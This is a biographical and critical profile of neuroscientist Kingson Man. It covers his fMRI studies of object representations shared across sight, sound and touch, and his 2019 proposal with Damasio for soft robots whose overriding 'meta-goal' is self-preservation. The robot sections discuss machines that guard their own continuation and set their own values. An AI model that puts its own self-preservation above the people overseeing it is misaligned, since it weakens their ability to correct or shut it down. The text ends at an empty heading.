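# Kingson Man: from brain imaging of the senses to the design of feeling machines

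## Training, research posts and the ideas Man took from Damasio

Kingson Man is a cognitive neuroscientist best known for research on how the brain recognises the same object through different senses, and for later work on machines. At the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles, Man scanned volunteers with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, and looked for activity patterns that represent an object whether a person sees, hears or touches it. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Man and Damasio proposed robots that would have to look after their own vulnerable bodies. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Man, Damasio and Neven described a small neural network that adjusts how fast it learns according to the objects it classifies.

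Antonio Damasio, Man's co-author on both machine papers, had supervised his doctorate. According to USC Dornsife's *Antonio Damasio* (2026), Damasio trained as a neurologist and neuroscientist, directs USC's Brain and Creativity Institute and is well known for his research on affect, decision-making and consciousness. Both parts of Man's work start from Damasio's theories, one about how the brain ties together the features of an object and the other about what feelings are for.

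### From Michigan to USC and City of Hope

Man's first research posts were at the University of Michigan. The *Kingson Man* entry on Academic Tree, a user-edited record of who trained whom in science, lists Man as a research assistant to David E. Meyer from 2004 to 2006 and to Martin Sarter from 2004 to 2008. That site is the only source for the dates, but Man thanked both in a USC dissertation, *Mapping the neural architecture of concepts* (2014), among the teachers who had taken a chance on a beginner. In 2008 Vinay Parikh, Man and colleagues reported that ABT-089, a drug that acts on the brain's nicotine receptors, set off stronger and sharper bursts of acetylcholine in the prefrontal cortex than nicotine did, and that these bursts depended on another signalling chemical, glutamate. Man's later work does not build on that result.

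Man's interest in consciousness went back to college, where Man read Damasio's book *The Feeling of What Happens*. In the dissertation's acknowledgements, Man recalled that most of the authority figures around at the time dismissed consciousness as a dead end or as an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own. Reading the book convinced Man that studying consciousness was the work to do. Man began graduate study under Damasio in 2009, according to Academic Tree.

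Man defended the dissertation on 14 May 2014, with Damasio chairing the committee. Its subject was how the senses come together in a single experience of the world, which Man described as "one small corner of the topic of consciousness". The dissertation contains a review of brain anatomy, two fMRI experiments and a re-analysis of their data across different people.

Kaspar Meyer (a different Meyer from the one in Michigan) and Jonas Kaplan, two other researchers at the institute, did much of the day-to-day teaching. Man called meeting them the greatest stroke of luck in graduate school and wrote that the work would have been impossible without them. In 2009 Meyer had published with Damasio a restatement of the theory that Man went on to test, and Kaplan and Meyer had used pattern analysis of fMRI data to study how people's brains respond to videos of touch. Kaplan is still at the institute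 and, according to USC Dornsife's *Jonas Kaplan*, co-directs the university's Dornsife Neuroimaging Center.

Less is recorded about Man's career after the doctorate. *Kingson Man*, a speaker page for the 2025 SXSW festival in Austin, Texas, lists a post as Research Assistant Professor in Neuroscience at USC and a period of work on deep learning at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but gives no dates for either. Speakers supply the text for these pages themselves. By 2025 Man was Principal Data Scientist in Precision Medicine at City of Hope, a medical centre in the Los Angeles area, designing AI tools for cancer care. Some match patients to clinical trials, and others summarise medical histories or extract data from them for research.

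No reliable source gives the date of Man's move to City of Hope. Man still used a USC address on the network paper of May 2022, so the move probably happened between then and the 2025 festival. Man still has a tie to Damasio's group, as USC Dornsife, the institute's college, now lists Man among the institute's affiliates, with City of Hope as the home institution.

### Who paid for the machine work

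Four funders supported the papers on machines. The earliest grants, which Man and Damasio acknowledged in their 2019 paper, went to Damasio alone and came from the Berggruen Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The Templeton grant is probably the one described in the foundation's *The Human Significance of Affective Intelligence*, worth $200,000 and running from January 2017 to January 2019, though the paper gives no grant number to confirm this. Damasio proposed theoretical work on the role of feeling in intelligence and an fMRI study of the insular cortex, a region important for representing feelings. The project description does not mention robots. The plan was to train a classifier to distinguish feelings by activity in the insular cortex, then test whether its accuracy for each person correlated with that person's scores on measures of intelligence. This is close to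 the method of Man's dissertation, which used sights and sounds instead of feelings.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, directly funded the work on feeling machines. Neurotree, a sister site of Academic Tree that matches public grants to researchers by algorithm, lists a 2020 to 2022 award to Man, with Damasio as co-principal investigator, titled "Homeostasis and Soft Robotics for the Construction of Feeling Machines". Soft robots are made from materials that deform easily and can be damaged and filled with sensors. Man and Damasio planned to simulate such robots on a computer, give them neural networks that combine several senses, and measure what the robots gained from having a body at risk, first individually and then in groups. They planned to build physical robots later.

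Man and colleagues thanked the NSF for a grant to Man and Damasio, very likely the same one. They also thanked Google, the employer of their co-author Hartmut Neven, for further funding to Man and Damasio. Their network classifies images and has no simulated body. It keeps the grant's central idea, a machine that its surroundings can harm, without the soft robot that was supposed to embody it.

### Convergence-divergence zones

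Sight and hearing depend on separate regions of the brain, yet someone who hears a bell behind a closed door can picture it swinging. Damasio proposed an explanation in three papers published in 1989. In his theory, groups of neurons called convergence-divergence zones link features from lower areas and can reactivate them.

The zones form a hierarchy, which Man described at the start of the dissertation. The early sensory cortices, at the bottom, map what the eyes, ears and skin detect. Signals from these maps converge on a first level of zones, each of which responds to a particular combination of features, such as a certain outline with a certain movement. Zones at the next level respond to combinations of those combinations, and this continues up to zones that take input from more than one sense. Connections also run downward at every stage, so a zone can reactivate the same features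 it detects.

The sound of the bell first produces a pattern of activity in the auditory cortex. This activity passes upward to a zone that experience has tuned to both that sound and the sight of a moving bell. The zone sends signals back down towards both senses, and those reaching the visual cortex restore part of the pattern that seeing a real bell swing would have caused. The top of the hierarchy holds only a link between the sound and the sight, not a picture of the bell. Man kept this view in the last chapter of the dissertation. There, a concept is a state of the whole brain that includes both the link and the sensory content it calls up, so activity in the link alone would not be a concept.

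Man presented the theory as a way to bridge an old division among philosophers. Empiricists, from Locke and Hume to the contemporary philosopher Jesse Prinz, hold that concepts consist of copies of perceptions, so the concept of a bell combines perceptions of bells one has seen, heard and handled. Nativists reject that dependence on experience. The psychologists Caramazza and Shelton argued in 1998 that certain categories of objects are innate because they mattered to our distant ancestors. Jerry Fodor went further and treated the concept of a bell as a marker that has no resemblance to a bell and becomes active when one is present.

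Damasio's theory includes both the sensory content and something like the marker, and makes each depend on the other. I would not call that a full reconciliation, if only because the zones acquire their tuning through experience, which is where empiricists say concepts come from.

Man conceded at the end of the dissertation that whether the work had explained concepts depended largely on how satisfactory one finds the empiricist account.

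The anatomy is better established. The dissertation's second chapter, which Man published in 2013 with Kaplan, Hanna Damasio and Antonio Damasio, reviews studies that traced nerve fibres through the brains of monkeys. Jones and Powell found in 1970 that each primary sensory area sends fibres to neighbouring areas devoted to the same sense, and that the orderly map in the primary area fades along the way. Those neighbouring areas converge on regions that serve several senses, most notably deep in the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove in the side of the brain. These regions also send fibres back. In 1972 Van Hoesen, Pandya and Butters traced the inputs to the entorhinal cortex, the gateway to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory. The main inputs came from three regions that already combine information from several senses.

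Tracing shows where fibres run, but not what information they carry. A region could respond to both the sight and the sound of a bell merely because it detects that something is there, or that sound and picture match. Damasio's theory implies, more specifically, that somewhere above the sensory cortices the pattern of activity for a bell should be partly the same whether a person sees or hears it, and should differ from the pattern for, say, a typewriter. Man's fMRI experiments tested that prediction.

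### Homeostasis, feeling and interoception

Damasio's theory of feeling starts from homeostasis, the regulation of a body's internal states within the range compatible with life. Much of this regulation happens without awareness, as when a sleeper's temperature and blood sugar stay within bounds all night. In his account, creatures with minds have a further layer of control, feeling, which is the mental expression of how well or badly the body's regulation is going. Hunger, thirst and pain are signs of trouble, and well-being is a sign that it is going well.

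Damasio calls these feelings "homeostatic" to separate them from the feelings of emotions, according to *Damasio's Homeostatic Feelings and Emergence of Consciousness*, a summary on the website of the science and philosophy television series Closer to Truth. The institute's research pages use the word more broadly, and USC Dornsife includes fear, anger, compassion and gratitude. The narrower sense is enough for Man's papers on machines.

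Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, using signals that nerves carry from the internal organs and smooth muscle by way of the spinal cord and brainstem. Sight and hearing are forms of exteroception, the sensing of the outside world. Damasio considers the difference important because the nervous system sits inside the body it monitors and the two can act on each other, whereas looking at a bell does nothing to the bell. Many interoceptive fibres also lack myelin, the insulating sheath around other nerve fibres, and Damasio argues that this leaves them open to signals along their whole length. The institute says its researchers believe these fibres play a role in producing feeling, so this part of the theory is best taken as a hypothesis.

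When the body runs short of water, for example, interoceptive signals reach the brain and the animal feels thirsty. It looks for water and drinks, its internal state moves back into range, and the thirst fades. A reflex might manage some of this, but in Damasio's view the feeling also makes the animal aware that something is wrong, so it can act deliberately, perhaps by putting off a drink until a predator has gone.

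Damasio also makes the much bolder claim that feelings are conscious by their nature and that consciousness first arose with them, long before complex perception and reasoning. Damasio acknowledges that this is the less common approach; most researchers have tied consciousness to cognition, especially vision. One can accept that feelings help regulate the body and still doubt that consciousness began with them.

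The distinction also applies to machines. A thermostat regulates temperature, but Damasio's definition does not imply that it feels cold, because a feeling has to be a mental expression of the body's state. Man and colleagues kept to that condition, writing of feelings in organisms capable of forming mental states and of a "feeling-like device" in machines.

The experiments in Man's dissertation dealt only with sight, sound and touch, so they did not test the theory of feeling. Man and Damasio combined the two theories in their plan for the NSF grant, which proposed neural networks that would connect a robot's internal and external sensing. The kind of convergence that links the sound of a bell to the sight of one would then also link the sight of an object to its effect on the robot's body.

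## How the brain represents an object across sight, sound and touch

Seeing a bell and hearing a bell produce very different brain activity, so any pattern they share is likely to be faint. Man looked for such a pattern by training a computer program to recognise objects from brain activity recorded while people perceived them through one sense, then testing it on activity recorded while people used another.

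### How crossmodal classification works

fMRI measures the brain in small blocks called voxels, which in Man's scans were 3 by 3 by 2.5 millimetres. The change in blood oxygen lags a few seconds behind the neurons' activity, and each voxel contains a huge number of neurons, so a scan cannot show what any one cell is doing.

In a traditional analysis, researchers test whether a region is more active in one condition than in another. This can miss differences within the region, which might respond equally strongly, on average, to a bell and a typewriter even though the bell activates some of its voxels more and the typewriter activates others more. In multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), researchers train a classifier to use the spatial pattern of activity to identify what a person perceived.

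Man used a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each voxel from labelled scans. For a new scan, it multiplies each voxel's activity by its weight, adds up the results and chooses "bell" or "typewriter" depending on whether the total is above or below a cut-off. Guessing between two objects would give an accuracy of 0.5. If the classifier reliably does better on scans it did not train on, the region's activity contains some information about which object the person perceived.

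In crossmodal classification, the researcher trains the classifier on scans of people hearing the objects and tests it, with the same weights, on scans of those people seeing them. It can succeed only if some feature of brain activity that distinguishes a bell from a typewriter when people hear them also distinguishes the two when people see them. Man took success as evidence of a modality-invariant representation, an activity pattern that is partly the same for an object whichever sense perceives it.

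A region that responds to both senses can fail this test even if it does more than detect that something is there. It might contain two intermingled groups of neurons, one that distinguishes sounds and another that distinguishes sights. *Multivariate cross-classification*, a review of the method by Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015), gives a possible example from research on movement. Dinstein and colleagues scanned people who made or watched the three gestures of "rock, paper, scissors". In one part of the parietal lobe, a classifier could identify the gestures people made and, separately, the gestures they watched. When the researchers trained it on one and tested it on the other, it did no better than chance.

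### The experiment with sight and sound

In *Sight and sound converge to form modality-invariant representations in temporoparietal cortex* (2012), Man, Kaplan and colleagues applied the test to six objects: a typewriter, a gong, a church bell, a chainsaw, a jackhammer and a pneumatic drill. They took a five-second clip of each from YouTube and split it into a silent video and a soundtrack played over a black screen. Before the scan, eight people watched the clips with their sound for ten minutes to learn which sound went with which object. In the scanner they saw each object 24 times and heard it 24 times, but never both at once. Because the scanner is loud, it stayed silent during each clip and took a single brain image two seconds after the clip ended.

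Separate scans of the same people picked out the four largest regions that responded to both sights and sounds. One of them was the posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS), a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that receives input from several senses. When the classifier trained and tested on the same sense there, its accuracy was 0.765 for sounds and 0.691 for videos. Across the senses its accuracy was lower, as Man reported in the dissertation, but still better than chance:

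| Region | Crossmodal accuracy (chance 0.5) | Significantly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| pSTS | 0.601 | Yes |
| Lateral premotor cortex | 0.505 | No |
| Medial premotor cortex | 0.506 | No |
| Anterior insula | 0.497 | No |
| Auditory cortex | 0.547 | Yes |
| Visual cortex | 0.490 | No |

Man put the auditory cortex result down to that region's partial overlap with the pSTS.

Six objects make fifteen pairs. According to the dissertation's text, the classifier told ten of them apart significantly above chance in the pSTS, while a figure caption gives twelve. Even ten pairs would require more information than a single either-or feature provides, since a feature such as whether the object is a power tool could separate at most nine.

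Man also searched the whole brain by running the classifier on one small sphere of voxels at a time. Only an area around the pSTS, almost entirely in the right hemisphere, consistently gave crossmodal information. Since language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, Man argued that the shared patterns were not just the objects' names. The evidence for that is weak, because the classifier's accuracy did not differ significantly between the left and right pSTS when Man compared them directly.

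It is also hard to say that the pSTS is the only such region. Same-sense accuracy was significantly lower in the two premotor regions and the insula than in the pSTS, which made a crossmodal effect harder to detect there. Man defended the modest crossmodal accuracy of 0.601 on the same grounds. A crossmodal classifier is unlikely to beat the weaker of the two same-sense results, which was 0.691, so that is a more realistic ceiling than 1. Earlier studies had also found that the superior temporal cortex contains millimetre-sized patches, some of which respond most to sounds, some to sights and some to the two together. Only the last kind could help a crossmodal classifier, and the others would add noise.

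Man called "invariance" a relative term. The result means that the sight and sound of a bell produce patterns that are more alike than those produced by the sight of a bell and the sound of a typewriter. At the end of the dissertation, Man wrote that the patterns described as similar are so different that the information they share is nearly undetectable.

### Imagery, rhythm and attention

Before each set of sounds, the researchers told participants to imagine the matching pictures as vividly as possible, and before each set of videos to imagine the sounds. They did this because, in an earlier study at the institute, people who watched silent videos reported hearing the sounds in their heads, and the more vivid the imagery, the better a classifier could identify the video from activity in the auditory cortex. But if someone watching a silent bell follows the instruction and imagines its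 ringing, the classifier may be matching heard sounds to imagined ones, which would make the result a comparison within one sense.

Man replied first that the scans used to locate the pSTS were taken without asking anyone to imagine anything, and second that earlier studies matching seen objects to imagined ones had succeeded in other regions, further down the visual system, and not in the pSTS. The first reply is weak because it concerns only how the researchers chose the region, and the scans they then classified still came from people who were imagining. The second reply is better but covers only vision. Man knew of no study that had tried to match heard sounds to imagined ones. Man accepted that such a match was possible in theory but thought it unlikely, because it would not explain why imagery should have this effect for hearing and not for sight.

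Another difficulty is that each silent video and its soundtrack came from the same five seconds of film, so the blows of the jackhammer had the same timing in both. A region that followed the rhythm of events, whatever produced them, might pass the test. Kaplan and colleagues warned of a similar problem with attention. If one object is more gripping than another in both senses, a classifier can tell them apart by how much attention they attract. They considered such explanations less convincing when there are several objects that differ in many ways, and six objects are certainly better than two. But a classifier could still tell all six apart by a single quality that varies in degree, such as tempo or how startling an object is.

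### Adding touch

In the next experiment Man used three objects: a wine glass, a whistle and a strip of Velcro. Eighteen people watched silent videos of Man tapping the glass, blowing the whistle and pulling the Velcro apart, listened to recordings of these actions, or felt the objects with both hands without looking. This time the video and sound came from different moments, so that their timing would not match. Man also dropped the instruction to imagine and asked people only to pay attention to what they sensed.

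Same-sense classification worked well, but crossmodal classification mostly failed when Man averaged over the whole group. In the regions that responded to both senses being tested, only classification between sight and touch beat chance, and it did so in both directions. Classification between sight and sound did not beat chance, although it had worked in 2012.

The effect of sight and sound was weaker once the new design removed the matching rhythm and the instruction to imagine. This is not a failed replication, because the experiment differed in other ways too. Man chose the voxels most active for both sight and sound, wherever in the brain they were, and did not test the pSTS by itself. He also used fewer objects, and people had no ten-minute session of watching and hearing them together. We cannot tell from this experiment which of these changes weakened the effect.

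Man then searched the whole brain with a different statistic, conjunction group analysis. It estimates the minimum number of the eighteen people who had above-chance accuracy at a given location, whereas an ordinary group test checks whether average accuracy is above chance. Man calculated the probability of reaching each person's accuracy by luck, combined these probabilities, and tested whether at least one person showed the effect, then at least two, and so on. Man assigned each location the largest number the data supported.

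For crossmodal classification, the highest score anywhere in the brain was five for sight and sound, three for sound and touch, and eight for sight and touch. The highest same-sense scores were 17 for sounds, 17 for videos and 13 for touch. A score of five means that at least five of the eighteen people had the shared pattern at that location, and the other thirteen may have had it too. The five cannot be identified from the score, and Man pointed out that one cannot simply pick the five highest scorers. Most importantly, the score does not show that people in general have such a pattern there. Man accepted this limitation in order to find effects whose location might vary between people. The maps also began from a lenient threshold, a Z-score of 0.95 rather than the usual one-sided 1.64, and were then corrected for the size of each cluster.

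The three crossmodal maps overlapped on both sides of the brain, in the postcentral gyrus, which processes touch, and the nearby supramarginal gyrus. Man saw these areas as candidates for a pattern common to all three senses, but acknowledged that the method compares only two senses at a time. The pattern that links sight to touch in these areas could therefore differ from the one that links sound to touch, and the two patterns could come from different people.

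The published version, *Convergent and invariant object representations for sight, sound, and touch* (Man, Damasio and colleagues, 2015), reported fewer crossmodal regions than the dissertation, each on one side of the brain. Sight and sound shared patterns at the right temporo-occipital junction, sound and touch in the left postcentral gyrus and parietal operculum, and sight and touch in the right postcentral and supramarginal gyri. These locations do not coincide, so the case for a single region that serves all three senses is weaker than it looked in the dissertation.

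### Do different people share the same patterns?

Two people can talk about bells only if they have roughly the same thing in mind. Man took this point from Fodor, who held that any theory of concepts must explain how people share them. Man then asked whether the patterns shared across the senses were also similar from one brain to the next.

For the 2012 data, Man warped the eight brains onto a common template, trained the classifier on seven people and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each person had been left out. In the pSTS, a classifier trained on seven people's responses to sounds could identify what the eighth person was seeing. The reverse also worked, and both results were significantly above chance. Crossmodal classification failed in the auditory and visual cortices. The chapter is inconsistent on a side result, the classification of sounds from other people's visual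 cortex, which is described as a success in the text but marked as not significant in the table.

Man predicted that in the three-sense data, patterns for touch would transfer between people less well than those for sight and sound, because everyone had seen and heard identical recordings but each person had handled the objects differently. For each test, Man took the two people with the best results, trained the classifier on one person's data and tested it on the other's. As predicted, the patterns for sight and sound transferred between people, but those for touch did not. Crossmodal classification between people worked for sight with sound and for sight with touch, but not for sound with touch.

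The success with sight and touch is odd, given that touch alone did not transfer between people. Man suggested that patterns common to sight and touch might tolerate variation in how people handle things. Picking the two best people does not guarantee that their patterns will match, so the test was fair in that respect. But the result is limited to two selected people at a time, whereas the test on the 2012 data used everyone.

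### The methods paper and two later studies

Kaplan and colleagues proposed the name "multivariate cross-classification" for the general method, which also works for comparisons other than those between senses, such as between perceiving and remembering. They advise researchers to report both directions of training and testing, so that they cannot choose the better one afterwards. They also advise care in selecting voxels by how well these work within one sense, because the voxels that best separate a seen apple from a seen banana may be useless for touch. Other groups have also used the method. In *No semantic information is necessary to evoke general neural signatures*, a study of how the brain responds to familiar faces, researchers trained and tested classifiers on two experiments with different participants and stimuli.

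The methods paper also covers language. In one study, a classifier trained on the brain activity of bilingual people reading the names of objects in Portuguese could identify the same objects when they read the names in English. In another study, of spoken Dutch and English words, the best results came from the left anterior temporal lobe and the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, close to where Man had found shared patterns for sights and sounds.

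Morteza Dehghani, Man and colleagues extended the question to whole stories in 2017. They scanned native speakers of English, Mandarin and Farsi who read the same stories in their own languages. A computer method converted the text of each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers used these lists and the brain scans to identify which story a person was reading. This worked even when the numbers came from a version of the story in another language. The most important regions belonged to the default mode network, a set of areas typically more active when people are not concentrating on an outside task.

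In 2020 Man, Kaplan, Damasio and another colleague tested perception directly, without a scanner. Researchers already knew that seeing a speaker's lips helps people hear speech. Man and his colleagues found that seeing an object also helps people hear the sound it makes, provided they are conscious of seeing it. This would be expected if the brain links an object's sight and sound, but it does not show where the link is.

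### Where later research places the shared patterns

The superior temporal sulcus still looks important, though it may not work as one unit. *Distinct portions of superior temporal sulcus combine auditory representations* (2025) presents evidence that each of the two main visual streams joins with hearing in a different part of the sulcus. Experience may also matter less there than Damasio's theory suggests. In *A modality-independent proto-organization of human multisensory areas* (2023), Setti, Handjaras and colleagues played a story as a film, as sound only or as video only to groups that included people born blind or deaf. Activity in the superior temporal cortex rose and fell together across the versions, even in people who had never had both sight and hearing. This similarity seems to lie in how the region follows events in general, and it need not extend to particular objects, whose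 sounds people have to learn.

Research on learning points to a region that Man's experiments did not pick out, the front of the temporal lobe. In *Experience transforms crossmodal object representations in the anterior temporal lobes* (2024), Li, Ladyka-Wojcik and colleagues gave people unfamiliar 3D-printed shapes and taught them which sound went with each. They scanned the participants before and after the training, using both the taught pairs and other combinations of the same shapes and sounds. Because the shapes and sounds were the same, any difference had to come from having learned the combination. Two areas, the temporal pole and the perirhinal cortex, showed such a difference. At first the perirhinal cortex responded mainly to shape, but this bias shrank with learning.

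These results support the idea that the brain stores links between the senses as well as the sensory features themselves. They also suggest why Man might have missed shared patterns at the front of the temporal lobe. Ordinary fMRI often loses signal there because of air in the nearby sinuses. Li and colleagues used a type of scan that recovers this signal, but Man used an ordinary one, so the lack of shared patterns in Man's results for that area is weak evidence that there are none.

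In the largest recent study, *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) scanned six people who each saw more than 8,000 photographs and written captions. They found patterns common to photographs and captions across a widespread network, mostly on the left, that included nearly every region earlier studies had proposed. Those earlier studies had disagreed considerably about location, which the researchers attributed partly to the studies' small, simple sets of stimuli. Man's experiments, which used three and six objects, are open to the same criticism. The difference in side between his results and theirs is less of a problem, because they used language and he used sounds such as a chainsaw's.

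Nikolaus and colleagues also asked their participants to imagine scenes. Classifiers trained only on photographs and captions could identify the imagined scenes, particularly in the areas with shared patterns. This weakens Man's second reply about imagery, which relied on the fact that earlier studies had matched seen and imagined objects only in other parts of the brain.

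## The 2019 proposal for machines with feelings

Man and Damasio first presented their idea at a symposium on conscious AI at Stanford in March 2019, in the paper *Homeostatically Motivated Intelligence for Feeling Machines*. The fuller version, the article on homeostasis and soft robotics, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that October. In it, they argued for building a certain kind of robot and suggested materials and software for it, but they had not built one and reported no experiment.

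Man posted on Twitter on 9 October, "We wrote a thing. hope you like it," then asked how to design machines with "something akin to feeling", in a message that Nerdist reproduced. Damasio has since spoken about the idea at more length, including in The Decision Lab's podcast interview *From feeling to knowing with Antonio Damasio*, which touched on what might happen if AI had "a little bit of vulnerability".

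### Whose goals?

Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio objected that this definition does not specify whose goals they are. Programmers give a chess program the goal of checkmate, and losing does not harm the program.

In a passage that ScienceAlert quotes, Man and Damasio called self-preservation a "meta-goal", placing it above an organism's other goals. An animal can look for food, shelter or a mate only as long as it maintains homeostasis, and according to Damasio's theory, feelings help it do this.

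Man and Damasio concluded that a machine with goals of its own would need a body that its surroundings can harm, sensors that detect the body's condition, and a constant aim of keeping that condition within bounds. They wrote that such a robot "would become its own locus of concern". Jung (2024), in *Are Religious Machines Possible?*, quotes the phrase and asks whether a robot aware of its own fragility might develop something like religion.

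They also expected the robot to work out its other goals and values for itself, without a designer listing them. But the designer would still have to give it the aim of self-preservation, which animals got from evolution, and choose which of its internal states matter and what range counts as healthy. Even so, the robot might well find ways of staying intact that nobody had planned.

Self-preservation may also not lead to greater intelligence. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) argues that countless species regulated their bodies for hundreds of millions of years before one of them developed complex abstract thought, so a robot with needs might simply behave like an animal. Language models have since become far more general without any body to protect. This shows that general ability can have other sources, though it doesn't refute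 a claim about robots in unpredictable physical surroundings.

### Ashby's homeostat and later machines

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a self-regulating machine, the homeostat, in the late 1940s and described it in the book *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four electrical units, each with a magnet that could swing from side to side. As a magnet moved, its unit sent a changing current to the other three, so a push on one magnet disturbed them all. If a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit jumped to a new random setting, which changed how the unit responded to the others. The switching continued until all four magnets settled near the middle. If Ashby reversed a connection, the switching resumed until the machine reached another stable arrangement.

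The homeostat adapted to changes that Ashby had not prepared it for, but it tried new settings at random and did not learn which ones had failed. Ashby had also chosen the limits it had to stay within, and if it never settled within them, it would have kept switching without being damaged.

Later robots came closer to having needs. Jung describes the "cyber rodents" of Kenji Doya and Eiji Uchibe, which learned to find battery packs that the researchers kept moving around a maze. The robots followed routine paths when their charge was high and tried new ones when it was low. They behaved more like hungry animals than the homeostat did. Still, a robot with a flat battery only needs recharging, whereas a starving animal loses the strength it needs to find food.

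### What soft materials add

A rigid robot with a metal shell can withstand most knocks but has few ways to sense them. A soft body full of sensors is easier to damage, but it gives the robot much more information about its own state and what is touching it. Man and Damasio wanted both the extra information and the vulnerability. They wrote that they would start "by, paradoxically, introducing vulnerability" where other designers might add armour or processing power.

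One material they discussed, according to Nerdist, is an electronic skin made of a rubbery base with droplets of liquid metal inside. When the skin ruptures, the droplets change how well electricity flows across the damaged surface. Other researchers had already made this skin.

Suppose a soft robotic hand covered in this skin picks up a broken glass. The edge cuts the palm, the metal in the skin spreads, and the change in conductivity signals the damage. An ordinary controller might treat this signal as a fault code and stop the hand. In the kind of robot Man and Damasio had in mind, the signal would lower a measure of the body's overall condition, and the robot would try to restore it by letting go of the glass and then seeking repair. If its cameras recorded the glass just before the cut, the robot could also learn that jagged edges predict damage, and next time it might hold the glass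 by its stem.

The damage would limit what the robot could do next, since a torn palm grips badly and senses less. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, later defined vulnerability as this effect of the body's state on the agent's ability to look after that state, which makes self-care harder as the body deteriorates. Ashby's homeostat lacked this property.

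### The link to Man's brain imaging

The abstract of the 2019 paper names two recent developments behind the proposal, soft robotics and "multisensory abstraction", which concerns what neural networks can learn from several kinds of input. Tom Siegfried of *Science News*, in an extract that the Genetic Literacy Project published, reports Man and Damasio's point that such a machine could "bridge across sensory modalities", for example by learning which lip movements go with which sounds. The soft hand needs the same ability to connect the look of broken glass with its feel, and both with the damage.

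Man's dissertation had also listed interoception, the sensing of the body, among the senses that still needed study. The robot paper may have been the next step, adding interoception to sight, sound and touch. The later plan for the NSF grant, which included networks for internal and external sensing, fits that reading, but this is an inference about how Man's thinking developed. The brain scans are not evidence that the robot would work. They concern how the brain combines the senses, which is a separate question from whether a machine benefits from having something at stake, and a robot could combine the senses quite differently.

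### What Man and Damasio claimed

According to the abstract, the machines would "exhibit equivalents to feeling", work better across a range of environments, and serve as a platform for investigating consciousness, intelligence and feeling itself.

Man and Damasio expected soft matter to help bring about something that approximates feeling, but wrote that it was "not sufficient to generate feeling on its own". They did not claim that a soft robot would feel pain as a person does, and they allowed that the "wet" biochemistry of living tissue might be necessary for experience like ours. They argued that even a robot without full inner experience would gain from acting as if it had feelings.

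This makes the second claim the easiest to test. An engineer could build two robots that differ only in whether they monitor and protect their own condition, then compare how they cope in unfamiliar places. The third is harder to test. Researchers could remove a robot's internal sensors, or make its body tougher, and observe how its behaviour changes. This would show them how internal sensing affects behaviour, but it could teach them about consciousness only if they already had reason to think the robot was conscious.

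### Regulation without experience

A Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, returns to its charging station when its battery runs low. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), a discussion of empathy in robots, compares low charge to hunger and treats the return as restoring homeostasis. But a Roomba, like a thermostat, presumably regulates itself without feeling anything, and a more complex robot might do the same.

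In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth holds that a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. Consciousness, in his view, is not primarily about what the system does, so good self-regulation is not enough to show that a machine is conscious.

*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) takes the opposite view. It defines a feeling by its role, as a state that is good or bad for the one who has it, differs in quality from other feelings, and takes priority over states that are not felt. An animal that is both thirsty and tired cannot attend to both needs at once, so one must take priority. The researchers are developing an artificial agent on these principles, which they compare to an agent that learns to play a computer game. They also cite Seth's concession that robots with bodies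 could have "real though non-biological forms of homeostasis". Seth excluded autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually produce their own parts, from this concession, so the two sides still disagree about how much of life a feeling machine would have to copy.

Defining feelings by their role makes the problem tractable, but a program could rank thirst above tiredness without feeling either, so the definition will not satisfy someone who doubts that the role is enough.

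Jung also considers an objection by the theologian Noreen Herzfeld, who holds that machines might reproduce much of the human emotional process but not how it feels. Herzfeld adds that even an AI with a body would lack human vulnerability, and that shared vulnerability makes real relationships possible. Jung replies that Man and Damasio's robot would be vulnerable, so on Herzfeld's own framework it might reach human-level cognition. This does not follow, because Herzfeld treats vulnerability as necessary for feeling, and a robot could be vulnerable and still lack whatever else feeling requires.

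### Real and simulated need

Critics can ask whether a robot's needs are real, since a weather program does not get wet and a program that stores the number 12 as its "energy" is not short of energy. *Desire homuncularism* describes the goals of systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, as "thin", however complex their models of the game. On this view, giving a model a body may not be enough to change its goals in this respect, because genuine caring is distributed and builds from the bottom up. *Questioning Computationalism*, a forum post, reports a related argument that a simulated person would lack the connection to a physical body needed to care for it. The same computation can run on many kinds of hardware, so it is less tied to any one of them.

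Man and Damasio's soft body is a fairly good reply, because glass that cuts the hand really does damage it, whatever the software records. The reply is weaker when the body is less physical, and much of the work since 2019 has moved towards such bodies. The plan for the NSF grant began with simulated robots. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) summarises the proposal as one about machines that keep their "virtual bodies" within a viable range. In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article for USC Dornsife, Crable explains that programmers could have an AI treat certain internal variables as its "health", with undesired actions upsetting the balance and good ones restoring it. Crable also reports that Damasio has received a US patent for the idea.

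In Crable's version, the designer decides which actions count as harmful to the machine. This could help control the machine, but it is much closer to ordinary reward and punishment than to having a robot discover its values by trying to stay intact.

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues try to state what a simulation would have to include. Damasio is a co-author, though Man is not. They call an agent "sensitive" if its surroundings can change its sensors, its means of acting or its way of choosing actions, and "mortal" if it can enter a state that it cannot recover from and that no outside reset will undo. In most simulations, an agent that dies starts again. They suggest, for example, making sensors wear out with damage or tying the sharpness of an agent's vision to its energy. Such an agent would have more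 at stake within its world than one whose energy is only a stored number, but the critics originally asked whether anything is at stake for the computer running it.

### Self-preservation and empathy

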